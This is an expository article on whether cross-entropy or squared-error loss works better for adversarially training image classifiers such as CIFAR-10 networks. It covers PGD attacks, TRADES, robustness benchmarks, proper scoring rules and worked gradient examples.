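# Cross-entropy and squared-error losses in adversarial training

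## Adversarial training and the losses compared

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually of images, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change its answer. An attack alters each training image to raise the network's loss, which measures how wrong the output is, and the network learns from the altered image instead of the original. The loss is nearly always cross-entropy. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (Liu, 2023) describes it as the default for the whole method. Squared error is the obvious alternative, and most arguments about swapping one for the other start from how they treat the wrong classes. With ordinary labels, cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct class, while squared error can also depend on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the wrong ones.

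Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as frog and truck. A network for CIFAR-10 takes in an image $x$ and puts out ten raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, one per class. These are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and that class is the network's answer. Adding the same constant to all ten logits does not change the probabilities.

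The label is also a vector with one entry per class. A one-hot label $y$ has a 1 for the target class $t$ (the labelled one) and a 0 for each of the nine non-target classes. A soft label gives some probability to non-target classes.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an image that lies within a fixed distance of a correctly classified image but that the network assigns to a different class. The usual distance is $\ell_\infty$ ("l-infinity"), the largest change to any single number in the image. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the standard CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255. Image files normally store 256 levels of brightness, so the attack may shift each red, green and blue value by up to eight levels in either direction, and it may shift all 3,072 values at once.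 The limit is small enough that an image of a frog should still look like a frog, so its true label should stay the same.

### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem in the form that most later work has kept:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

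Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $\epsilon$ for the limit on its size and $L$ for the loss. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that makes the loss as large as possible for fixed weights. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it, which is a stronger guarantee than resisting a particular list of attacks.

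The catch is that nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size. Trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. Each step moves the image according to

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

with step size $\alpha$ and a projection $\Pi$ that brings the image back inside the limit.

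In each training step, the program draws a batch of, say, 128 images and adds a little random noise to each. With the weights fixed, it computes the loss and differentiates it with respect to the pixels. It uses only the sign of each derivative, moving every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss. It then clips each value to within 8/255 of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. It repeats the process from the loss computation onward, for ten updates in all in Liu's setup. Mądry and colleagues used seven on CIFAR-10. Four updates are enough to move a pixel value from the original to the 8/255 limit, so ten allow it to reverse direction if the gradient changes sign on the way.

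The program updates the weights only after it has perturbed the images. It runs the perturbed images through the network, computes the loss again, differentiates it with respect to the weights this time, and takes a gradient step to reduce it. The network has then changed slightly, so the next batch needs a new attack. The extra passes through the network make the method slow. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) write in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

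The weight update treats the perturbed image as fixed data, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that for a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient at an exact inner maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds here, because common network components have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. The justification therefore rests partly on their training runs, in which the loss on perturbed images fell steadily.

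A training step uses $L$ in two places. The attack uses its gradient with respect to the pixels to choose the perturbed image, and the update uses its gradient with respect to the weights to train the network on that image. The formula has the same $L$ in both places, but a program can use different losses, such as cross-entropy for the attack and squared error for the update. A claim that squared error "replaces" cross-entropy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the loss changed in the attack, the update, or both.

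The goal of training is to misclassify as few images as possible. Gradient methods can't minimise the number of misclassified images because it is flat almost everywhere and changes only in jumps, and minimising it directly is NP-hard in general, even without an attacker. Trainers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. Cross-entropy and squared error are both surrogate losses, which is why the choice between them is open.

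### Cross-entropy and the several squared errors

Cross-entropy between a label $y$ and predicted probabilities $p$ is $-\sum_i y_i \log p_i$. With a one-hot label every term but one vanishes, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CE}(y, p) = -\log p_t$$

The loss is zero when the network gives the target class probability 1, and it grows without bound as that probability falls towards 0.

Some papers on this subject write "KL divergence" where others write cross-entropy. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from label to prediction is

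$$\mathrm{KL}(y \,\|\, p) = \sum_i y_i \log \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

With a one-hot label, the non-target terms of the KL divergence again contribute nothing (by convention $0 \log 0 = 0$), and the target term is $1 \cdot \log(1/p_t) = -\log p_t$, so the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy. With a fixed soft label, the two losses differ by the label's entropy, which doesn't depend on the weights, so training behaves the same way under either. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compares squared error with a "KL" baseline in standard adversarial training, and that baseline is the ordinary cross-entropy method.

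"Square loss" is a much looser term, and papers use it for at least three different things.

Pang and colleagues keep the softmax and measure the squared distance between the probabilities and the label:

$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

This is squared error on probabilities, which statisticians call the Brier score, and it cannot exceed 2. Liu tests a version of it as the "original square loss", although the formula in his paper is for the unsquared distance. That may be only a slip of notation, but it matters because Pang and colleagues treat the distance and its square as separate losses.

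Squared error on logits drops the softmax and compares the raw scores with the label, often after rescaling:

$$k\,(z_t - M)^2 + \sum_{j \neq t} z_j^2$$

In Liu's "rescaled square loss", the constant $M$ sets the score that the target class should reach, $k$ weights the target-class term, and every other score should go to zero.

Other methods fix one vector per class in advance and penalise the squared distance between the target class's vector and either the network's output or its features (the activations of a layer before the logits). The vectors' length can differ from the number of classes. If the vectors are one-hot and the output is the logits, penalising the output's distance is the same as using squared error on logits with $k = M = 1$.

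These are not minor variants of one loss. Take a problem with three classes where the first is the target, and two possible outputs, with no rescaling:

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | Cross-entropy | Squared error on probabilities | Squared error on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.551 | 0.270 | 0 |

Cross-entropy and squared error on probabilities both favour the confident output in the top row. Squared error on logits reverses the ranking, with zero error for the bottom row and a large error for the top row, whose scores overshoot their targets. Adding 5 to every logit would change only the last column of the table. A theorem or experiment about one kind of squared error may therefore have little bearing on another, so each result needs a label identifying which kind it concerns.

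Much of the modern interest in squared error for classification comes from *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020), which did not study adversarial attacks. Hui and Belkin took published network designs for language, speech and vision, kept the settings that earlier researchers had reported for cross-entropy, and retrained with squared error. They adjusted the learning rate and, for tasks with 42 or more classes, rescaled the loss. Squared error did as well as cross-entropy or better in 22 of 28 tasks, and its results varied less between random initializations in 21. Because the settings came from work with cross-entropy, the comparison, if anything, favored cross-entropy.

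In Hui and Belkin's experiments, square loss was weakest on vision, the area that matters for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet reached 95.9% accuracy with square loss and 96.3% with cross-entropy, while a vision transformer reached 99.3% and 99.2%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 did equally well with both losses. Only EfficientNet showed a real gap, with 74.6% for square loss and 77.0% for cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin are wary of concluding much from a single architecture, which seems right.

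Their paper describes square loss as "also known as the Brier score", which is misleading because the experiments used squared error on logits. They removed the softmax because it appeared to get in the way of optimisation. Two years later, Pang and colleagues put it back. The clean-data result is therefore a reason to take squared error seriously, but it doesn't directly support the version that Pang and colleagues use.

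### TRADES

Not all adversarial training follows the min-max formula to the letter. The main variant is TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues, which trains on the clean image and adds a penalty if the prediction moves under attack. In the form common in later work, it minimises the average over the data of

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, p(x)\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

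where $p(x)$ is the prediction on the clean image and $p(x')$ the prediction on the perturbed one. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of instability. (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$ and use 1 and 6 in their main experiments; 6 is also the value in the basic experiments of Pang and colleagues.) A small $\beta$ favours accuracy on clean images, and a large one favours predictions that stay put.

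The label appears only in the clean term. The attack searches for the image whose prediction differs most from the clean prediction, whether or not the clean prediction was right, so $p(x)$ serves as a soft label. Because the target is the clean prediction, the penalty and its gradient are both zero at the clean image. An attack starting there would never move, so the algorithm first adds a small amount of random noise. TRADES also has more places where squared error can be used. It can be used in the clean term, the penalty, or both, and within the penalty it can be used for the attack, the update, or both.

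### How researchers score robustness

The score usually quoted is robust accuracy, which would ideally be the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so in practice researchers report the share classified correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. This is an upper bound, since an attack may fail because it is poor rather than because the network is robust, and the score alone doesn't show which.

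Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to reduce this problem. It is a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a loss built from differences between logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and works by querying the network with altered images. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. This variety matters for comparing losses because a network trained with an unusual loss might resist one kind of attack without being robust.

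RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It sets the $\ell_\infty$ limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Its maintainers run the standard evaluation themselves, mark entries that used extra training data, and list a lower accuracy if another attack finds one. They exclude some types of model, such as networks with random components, that tend to hinder standard attacks without being much more robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

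The results also depend on which saved copy of the network is tested. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls while the training loss is still going down (robust overfitting), so the best checkpoint, the copy with the highest robust accuracy during training, can differ a good deal from the final one. The final checkpoint also depends on the length of training. Liu's baseline runs for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, while Pang and colleagues stop their basic runs at 110. Choosing the best checkpoint requires an attack, which in turn requires a loss. Pang and colleagues choose their best checkpoints on a separate validation set, using PGD on squared error for the networks trained with squared error and PGD on KL divergence for the baselines.

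## What each loss reads from the predicted probabilities

With a one-hot label, cross-entropy depends on the target-class probability $p_t$ alone. Squared error on probabilities has a second part:

$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = (1-p_t)^2 + \sum_{j \neq t} p_j^2$$

Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, write the Brier score in the same form. The first term depends on how far the target class's predicted probability is below 1, and the second on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes.

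In a four-class problem with the target class listed first, a network might output (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) for one image and (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) for another. The first prediction is correct because the target class has the highest probability, and the second is wrong. Cross-entropy is $-\log 0.4 = 0.916$ for both. Squared error is $0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48$ for the first and $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$ for the second.

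A low enough value of either loss guarantees that the prediction is correct. For squared error, the threshold is 1/2. If some wrong class has at least as much probability as the target, squared error is at least $(1-p_t)^2 + p_t^2$, which never falls below 1/2. The prediction above with a squared error of 0.48 is therefore correct. For cross-entropy, the threshold is $\log 2 = 0.693$, because $p_t$ alone guarantees a correct prediction only when it exceeds 1/2. A prediction with a cross-entropy of 0.916 could be correct or incorrect.

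Squared error can also be lower for a wrong prediction than for a correct one when both errors are above 1/2. If the first class is the true one, the prediction (0.3, 0.31, 0.195, 0.195) is wrong and has a squared error of 0.662, while (0.3, 0.29, 0.29, 0.12) is correct and has a squared error of 0.673. The correct prediction has the larger error because it gives two wrong classes almost as much probability as the true class.

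Any two predictions with the same $p_t$ have the same cross-entropy, but training with cross-entropy still pushes down the scores of wrong classes. Every logit appears in the softmax denominator, so a higher score for a wrong class lowers $p_t$ and raises the loss.

### Most distances lose the same information

Squared error measures a distance between two whole vectors, but most such distances don't keep the extra information that it keeps. Pang and colleagues trained networks with eight losses of this general type. The table gives the value of seven of them for a one-hot label; the eighth is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

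| Loss | Value with a one-hot label | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (KL divergence) | $-\log p_t$ | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | $\log 2 + \tfrac12\left[p_t \log p_t - (1+p_t)\log(1+p_t)\right]$ | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| $\ell_1$ distance | $2(1-p_t)$ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Squared $\ell_1$ distance | $4(1-p_t)^2$ | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| $\ell_\infty$ distance | $1-p_t$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
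| $\ell_2$ distance | square root of squared error | 0.693 | 0.849 |
| Squared error | $(1-p_t)^2 + \sum_{j \neq t} p_j^2$ | 0.48 | 0.72 |

The $\ell_1$ distance adds up the absolute differences. The target class contributes $1-p_t$, and the wrong classes together contribute their total probability, which is also $1-p_t$ however it is divided among them. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest single difference, which is always the target class's $1-p_t$ because no wrong class can have a higher probability than that.

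The KL and Jensen–Shannon rows follow from a more general rule. Both belong to the f-divergences, a family that compares two distributions through the ratios of their probabilities:

$$D_f(y \,\|\, p) = \sum_i p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{y_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$, and choosing $f(u) = u \log u$ gives KL divergence. With a one-hot label the ratio is $1/p_t$ for the target class and 0 for every other class. Each wrong class then contributes $p_j f(0)$, and the sum collapses to

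$$D_f(y \,\|\, p) = p_t\, f\!\left(\frac{1}{p_t}\right) + (1-p_t)\, f(0)$$

Every f-divergence from a one-hot label depends on $p_t$ alone. Swapping the two arguments gives another function of $p_t$ alone or, for some divergences, infinity.

Whether a loss is a distance in the mathematical sense therefore doesn't determine whether it keeps the non-target information. The $\ell_1$ distance satisfies the triangle inequality but loses this information, while squared error violates the inequality but keeps it. Pang and colleagues argue for distances in general, and that argument needs support separate from any argument about wrong classes. Their list does include a useful control. The squared $\ell_1$ distance is four times the first term of squared error and has no second term, so comparing the two losses is one way to test whether the second term matters.

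In research on mislabelled training data, too, a loss formula can contain a term for every class and still depend only on the labelled class's probability, $p_t$. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) describes an earlier framework that divides losses into "active" ones, which act directly only on the labelled class, and "passive" ones, which also explicitly lower the other classes' probabilities. The framework counts mean absolute error as passive, but on softmax outputs this loss is proportional to $1-p_t$.

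### How much squared error keeps

Fix $p_t$ and let the network divide the remaining $1-p_t$ among the $K-1$ wrong classes in any way. The sum of their squares is smallest when they share it equally and largest when one class takes it all, which gives

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_t)^2 \;\le\; \sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 \;\le\; 2(1-p_t)^2$$

The two predictions in the four-class example sit exactly at the ends of this range, at $\tfrac43 \times 0.36$ and $2 \times 0.36$.

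With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so $p_t$ fixes its probability and squared error is just $2(1-p_t)^2$. Experiments on binary problems therefore can't show whether non-target information helps. The toy problem that Pang and colleagues use to illustrate their theory has two classes, so the spread over wrong classes cannot affect the result.

With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, squared error lies between 1.11 and 2 times $(1-p_t)^2$. At $p_t = 0.9$ the range is 0.011 to 0.020, which is too narrow to matter much. At $p_t = 0.5$ it is 0.28 to 0.50. The upper bound is always 1.8 times the lower bound, but the gap between them is proportional to $(1-p_t)^2$. When the network misclassifies an image, $p_t$ is at most 1/2, so the range is at least 0.22 wide. Adversarial training produces many such images because the attack is designed to cause misclassification.

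Squared error depends on how the non-target probability is divided among the wrong classes, but not on which class gets which share. Suppose a ten-class network gives an image of a cat 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". Its squared error is 0.32, and it would be the same if the 0.4 had gone to "truck". Spreading the 0.4 evenly over all nine wrong classes lowers the error to 0.178. If the cat looks a bit like a dog, the first prediction is the most informative of the three, yet it ties for the worst score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make a related point about forecasts of continuous quantities, where the quadratic and logarithmic scores give no credit for assigning high probability to values near the one that occurs.

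Squared error penalises a high predicted probability on a wrong class, whichever class it is. It therefore provides no information that cats resemble dogs more than trucks. That information must come from another source, such as soft labels.

Squared error on logits behaves differently again, because logits don't have to sum to a fixed value. For example, with three classes, the target first and no rescaling, one image might have logits (1, −2, −2) and another (1, 2, 2). Squared error is 8 for both, although the softmax probability of the target class is 0.909 for the first image and 0.155 for the second. A confident correct answer and a clear mistake get the same loss because squared error penalises a wrong class as much for scoring below zero as for scoring above it.

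The hybrid loss squentropy has a term of the same kind, but the bounds above don't apply to it. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) adds the average squared score of the wrong classes to cross-entropy, on the grounds that cross-entropy's gradient for those classes is weak.

### Proper scoring rules and locality

Statisticians compared these two losses, mostly for grading forecasts, long before anyone trained deep networks with them. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Brier proposed the quadratic rule in 1950, and the logarithmic rule dates back at least to Good in 1952. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with the first general characterisation, in 1956, and describes how the theory spread through meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s.

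Its central idea is honesty. Gneiting and Raftery define a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities that she actually believes, and as strictly proper if every other report does worse. For a classifier, the true class probabilities for a given input, $q$, take the place of the belief. If the label is a random draw from $q$, the expected losses are

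$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SE}] = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2 + 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$$

where SE is squared error on probabilities. In each line only the first term depends on the prediction, and it reaches zero only at $p = q$. Both losses are therefore strictly proper. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, proves the fact behind the second line, that the mean minimises expected squared error. The mean of the one-hot labels is $q$.

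Cross-entropy is a local scoring rule and squared error is not. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) calls a rule local if it evaluates a forecast using only the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Bernardo (1979) showed in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* that, under regularity conditions, a proper local rule must be logarithmic, up to a scale factor and a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. For a finite set of classes, this result requires more than two classes, as *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) states.

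Suppose a loss $\varphi(p_t)$ is smooth and uses the same $\varphi$ for every class. Its expected value is $\sum_i q_i \varphi(p_i)$, and the probabilities $p_i$ must sum to one. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the minimum can fall at $p = q$ only if $q_i \varphi'(q_i)$ is the same for every class. With three or more classes, any two positive numbers that sum to less than one can be the probabilities of two classes, because the other classes can make up the remainder. So $u\varphi'(u)$ must be the same for all $u$ between 0 and 1, and only a multiple of $-\log u$ plus a constant satisfies that. With two classes, $u\varphi'(u)$ only has to take the same value at $u$ and $1-u$, a condition that $(1-u)^2$ also meets.

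This rules out most of the losses in the table. Suppose the true probabilities for an image are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The expected cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest when the predicted probabilities match these. The expected $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances are lowest at (1, 0, 0), because a linear loss is minimized by giving all the probability to the most likely class. Gneiting and Raftery make the same objection to the linear score. The expected Jensen–Shannon divergence is lowest at about (0.805, 0.097, 0.097), and the expected squared $\ell_1$ distance at (0.714, 0.143, 0.143).

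That last figure shows a use for the non-target term that is unrelated to attacks. With more than two classes, $(1-p_t)^2$ alone leads to overconfidence, and adding $\sum_{j\neq t} p_j^2$ corrects it.

A loss can depend on the predicted probabilities of the non-target classes and still not be proper. With three classes, predicting (1, 0, 0) minimizes the expected unsquared $\ell_2$ distance whenever the first class has a true probability above one half. If Liu trained with the unsquared distance in his formula, his "original square loss" is not proper, unlike the Brier score.

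Cross-entropy and squared error are also two members of one family. Dawid and colleagues call it the Tsallis score, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* calls it the α-power score. After rescaling and adding a constant, the loss is

$$L_\gamma = \sum_i p_i^\gamma + \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}\left(1 - p_t^{\gamma-1}\right), \qquad \gamma > 1$$

At $\gamma = 2$ this is squared error plus 1. As $\gamma$ falls towards 1, the second part approaches $-\log p_t$, and the first approaches the sum of the probabilities, which is always 1. The spread of probability over the wrong classes therefore gradually stops affecting the loss. In the four-class example, the gap between the correct and the wrong prediction is 0.24 at $\gamma = 2$, about 0.20 at $\gamma = 1.5$, and zero in the limit. Every member of the family is strictly proper, so a trainer could choose how much the spread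 counts and still have a strictly proper loss.

Statisticians disagree about whether a scoring rule should be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability assigned to the true outcome. Bernardo held that it should be when judging a scientist's conclusions, a view that Gneiting and Raftery consider "subject to debate". Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, agrees with Bernardo, arguing that non-local rules can produce "unfortunate" evaluations and that any assessment of probability forecasts should include the logarithmic score.

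Squared error can be lower for a forecast that gives the true class less probability. If the first of four classes is the true one, the squared error is 0.72 for (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) but 0.653 for a forecast that gives the true class 0.3 and splits the rest evenly. That ranking looks perverse to someone who bets on the probabilities but sensible to someone who counts correct classifications, because only the second forecast picks the right class. Robust accuracy measures correct classifications, so Du's objection matters less here than it would in weather forecasting.

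### What the label discards and what the loss discards

None of this means that cross-entropy training throws away everything about the non-target classes. Imagine 100 nearly identical images, of which annotators labelled 60 "cat", 20 "dog" and 20 "deer". If the network gives them all the same prediction, the total cross-entropy is

$$-60\log p_{\text{cat}} - 20\log p_{\text{dog}} - 20\log p_{\text{deer}}$$

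Cross-entropy averaged over many labels depends on all three predicted probabilities, and its minimum is at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Averaged squared error has the same minimum. A single "cat" label doesn't record that the image could have passed for a dog, so neither loss can recover that from one label, but both can recover it by averaging over many.

CIFAR-10 has only one label per image, so the averaging works only across different images that the network treats alike. A large enough network can instead fit each label separately. Both losses then approach zero as $p_t$ approaches 1, leaving no probability for the wrong classes. The two losses therefore have the same ideal prediction whether the labels average out or the network memorises them, but they score imperfect predictions differently. Du notes that strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts in different orders, and this applies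 to a network's predictions during training.

Rearranging squared error makes its extra ingredient easier to see. Lemire Paquin and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2 = 1 - 2p_t + \sum_i p_i^2$$

The final sum runs over all classes and has the same value whichever class the label names, so the label enters squared error only through $p_t$, just as it enters cross-entropy. The sum adds a fixed preference for spread-out predictions, which is closer to a regulariser than to a source of information about the image. Lemire Paquin and colleagues remove the sum because the remaining loss, a multiple of $1-p_t$ up to a constant, has the same total over all possible labels whatever the prediction. That property protects training against labels that are wrong at random.

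In ordinary training, where the input stays fixed, the true class probabilities minimize both expected losses. As Pang and colleagues point out, this is no longer true in general once an attacker chooses the input. Cross-entropy ignores how probability is spread over the wrong classes only when the label is one-hot. The TRADES penalty uses the clean prediction as a soft label, so it depends on the probability of every class.

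## How each loss moves the network's outputs

Training uses only the derivatives of a loss, never its value. By the chain rule, the gradient that updates the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\, \nabla_\theta z_j$$

The vectors $\nabla_\theta z_j$ describe how the weights affect each logit, and they are the same for every loss. The choice of loss affects the weight gradient only through the derivatives $\partial L / \partial z_j$, one per class. A negative derivative pushes that class's logit up, and a positive one pushes it down. Two losses can have different values for the same prediction and still push the logits in much the same way, so comparing their effects requires comparing these derivatives.

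### The logit gradients

Softmax probabilities respond to the logits according to

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - p_j)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy with a one-hot label is $-\log p_t$, whose derivative with respect to $p_t$ is $-1/p_t$. Multiplying the two cancels $p_t$ and leaves

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j$$

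Cross-entropy's update pushes each wrong class's logit down in proportion to that class's probability, so a wrong class at 0.6 gets three times the push of a wrong class at 0.2. This is the main qualification to the claim that cross-entropy discards information about the wrong classes. The squared length of the gradient with respect to the logits is $\sum_j (p_j - y_j)^2$, which is the quantity that squared error on probabilities minimises.

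What cross-entropy does ignore is the spread when it sets the push on the target logit, which is always $-(1-p_t)$.

For squared error on probabilities, let $r = p - y$. Every probability now contributes to the loss, so the chain rule gives a sum over classes:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{SE}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_i 2 r_i\, p_i (\mathbb{1}[i=j] - p_j) = 2p_j\Big(r_j - \sum_k p_k r_k\Big)$$

For the target class, the bracket equals minus the squared error, so the gradient with respect to the target logit is $-2p_t \cdot \mathrm{SE}$. This gradient depends on how probability is spread over the wrong classes, and it has a factor of $p_t$ that cross-entropy's gradient lacks.

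The table gives both gradients for four predictions, with the target class listed first.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy gradient | Gradient of squared error on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (−0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (−0.384, 0.128, 0.128, 0.128) |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.6, 0, 0) | (−0.576, 0.576, 0, 0) |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0) | (−0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0) | (−0.292, 0.384, −0.092, 0) |
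| (0.01, 0.99, 0, 0) | (−0.99, 0.99, 0, 0) | (−0.039, 0.039, 0, 0) |

Cross-entropy's gradient on the target logit is −0.6 whether one wrong class holds all the remaining probability or three share it. Squared error's gradient is 1.5 times as large in the first case (−0.576) as in the second (−0.384). This difference is smaller than the phrase "discards information" suggests.

In the third prediction, squared error raises the logit of a wrong class along with the target's. That class has probability 0.1 and a gradient of −0.092. Raising its logit helps because moving probability from the dominant wrong class to a minor one lowers the loss. Cross-entropy never raises a wrong class's logit. Squared error raises the logit of wrong class $j$ only when $\sum_k p_k^2 > p_t + p_j$. This happens only on misclassified images, because $\sum_k p_k^2$ can't exceed the largest probability, which is $p_t$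 when the image is classified correctly.

### Weak gradients on bad mistakes

The difference is much larger in the last row, where the network gives the target class a probability of 0.01 and almost all the rest to one wrong class. The cross-entropy gradient on the target logit is −0.99, close to its largest possible magnitude. The squared-error gradient is −0.039, about 25 times smaller.

The cause is the softmax, which is nearly flat when a probability is close to 0 or 1. Cross-entropy's derivative contains a factor of $1/p_t$, which grows just fast enough to cancel the flatness, and squared error's has no such factor. The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) derive the same effect for a single output passed through a sigmoid, the two-class version of softmax. The squared-error derivative is proportional to the sigmoid's slope, while the cross-entropy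 derivative is the output minus the label.

*On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification* (Janocha and Czarnecki, 2017) proves that the derivatives of squared error on probabilities rise and then fall as the logit changes, and approach zero at both extremes. When one other class holds all the non-target probability, the gradient with respect to the target logit is $-4p_t(1-p_t)^2$. Its size peaks at 0.593 when $p_t = 1/3$.

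Squared error on probabilities can't exceed 2, so it has to level off as the target logit falls, which makes its gradient vanish. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. On a bad mistake, it grows by almost exactly one unit for each further unit the target logit falls behind, so its gradient doesn't vanish.

The two losses therefore push hardest on different images. In a batch of two images, one with $p_t = 1/3$ and one with $p_t = 0.01$, each with a single rival, the image with $p_t = 0.01$ supplies 60% of the total push on the target logits under cross-entropy and 6% under squared error.

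Squared error also takes longer to undo a confident mistake. Suppose gradient descent could adjust the two competing logits directly, with a step size of 0.1. Starting from $p_t = 0.01$, cross-entropy would make the two classes equally likely in about 28 steps and squared error in about 145. Starting from $p_t = 0.001$, they would take about 40 and 1,280 steps. A real network shares its weights across images, so learning from other images may correct a badly misclassified one sooner, but the image itself contributes very little to the correction.

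The difference between the two losses matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training because the attack is designed to lower $p_t$. Under cross-entropy, the update raises the target logit more strongly as $p_t$ falls. Under squared error with a single rival class, this is true only until $p_t$ falls to 1/3. Below 1/3, lowering $p_t$ further reduces the image's influence on the weights.

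At the start of training, the network gives all $K$ classes roughly equal probability. When the probabilities are equal, the gradient of squared error is exactly $2/K$ times that of cross-entropy, which is a fifth with ten classes and a fiftieth with 100. A higher learning rate can make up for a constant factor like this, but not for the uneven weighting between images, which changes as the predictions do.

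How much the weak gradients hinder training in practice is less clear. Janocha and Czarnecki trained small networks without an attacker on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They found that networks with hidden layers learned much more slowly with squared error on probabilities than with most of the other losses. They used Adam, an optimiser that largely compensates for uniformly small gradients, so the uneven weighting is the likelier cause. On CIFAR-10, though, a small convolutional network, also trained without an attacker, did about as well with squared error on probabilities as with cross-entropy.

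Weak gradients can also help. If an annotator has labelled a dog "cat" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 99%, cross-entropy pushes hard towards the wrong label, while squared error barely changes the prediction. Lemire Paquin and colleagues explain mean absolute error's robustness to wrong labels the same way, since badly misclassified examples are more likely to be mislabelled. They add that it also trains more slowly and tends to underfit. Janocha and Czarnecki randomised a share of the MNIST training labels and found that deep networks trained with squared error on probabilities were more robust to the wrong labels than those trained with cross-entropy. The same networks were also more robust to random noise added to the images, which is a much weaker test than an attack.

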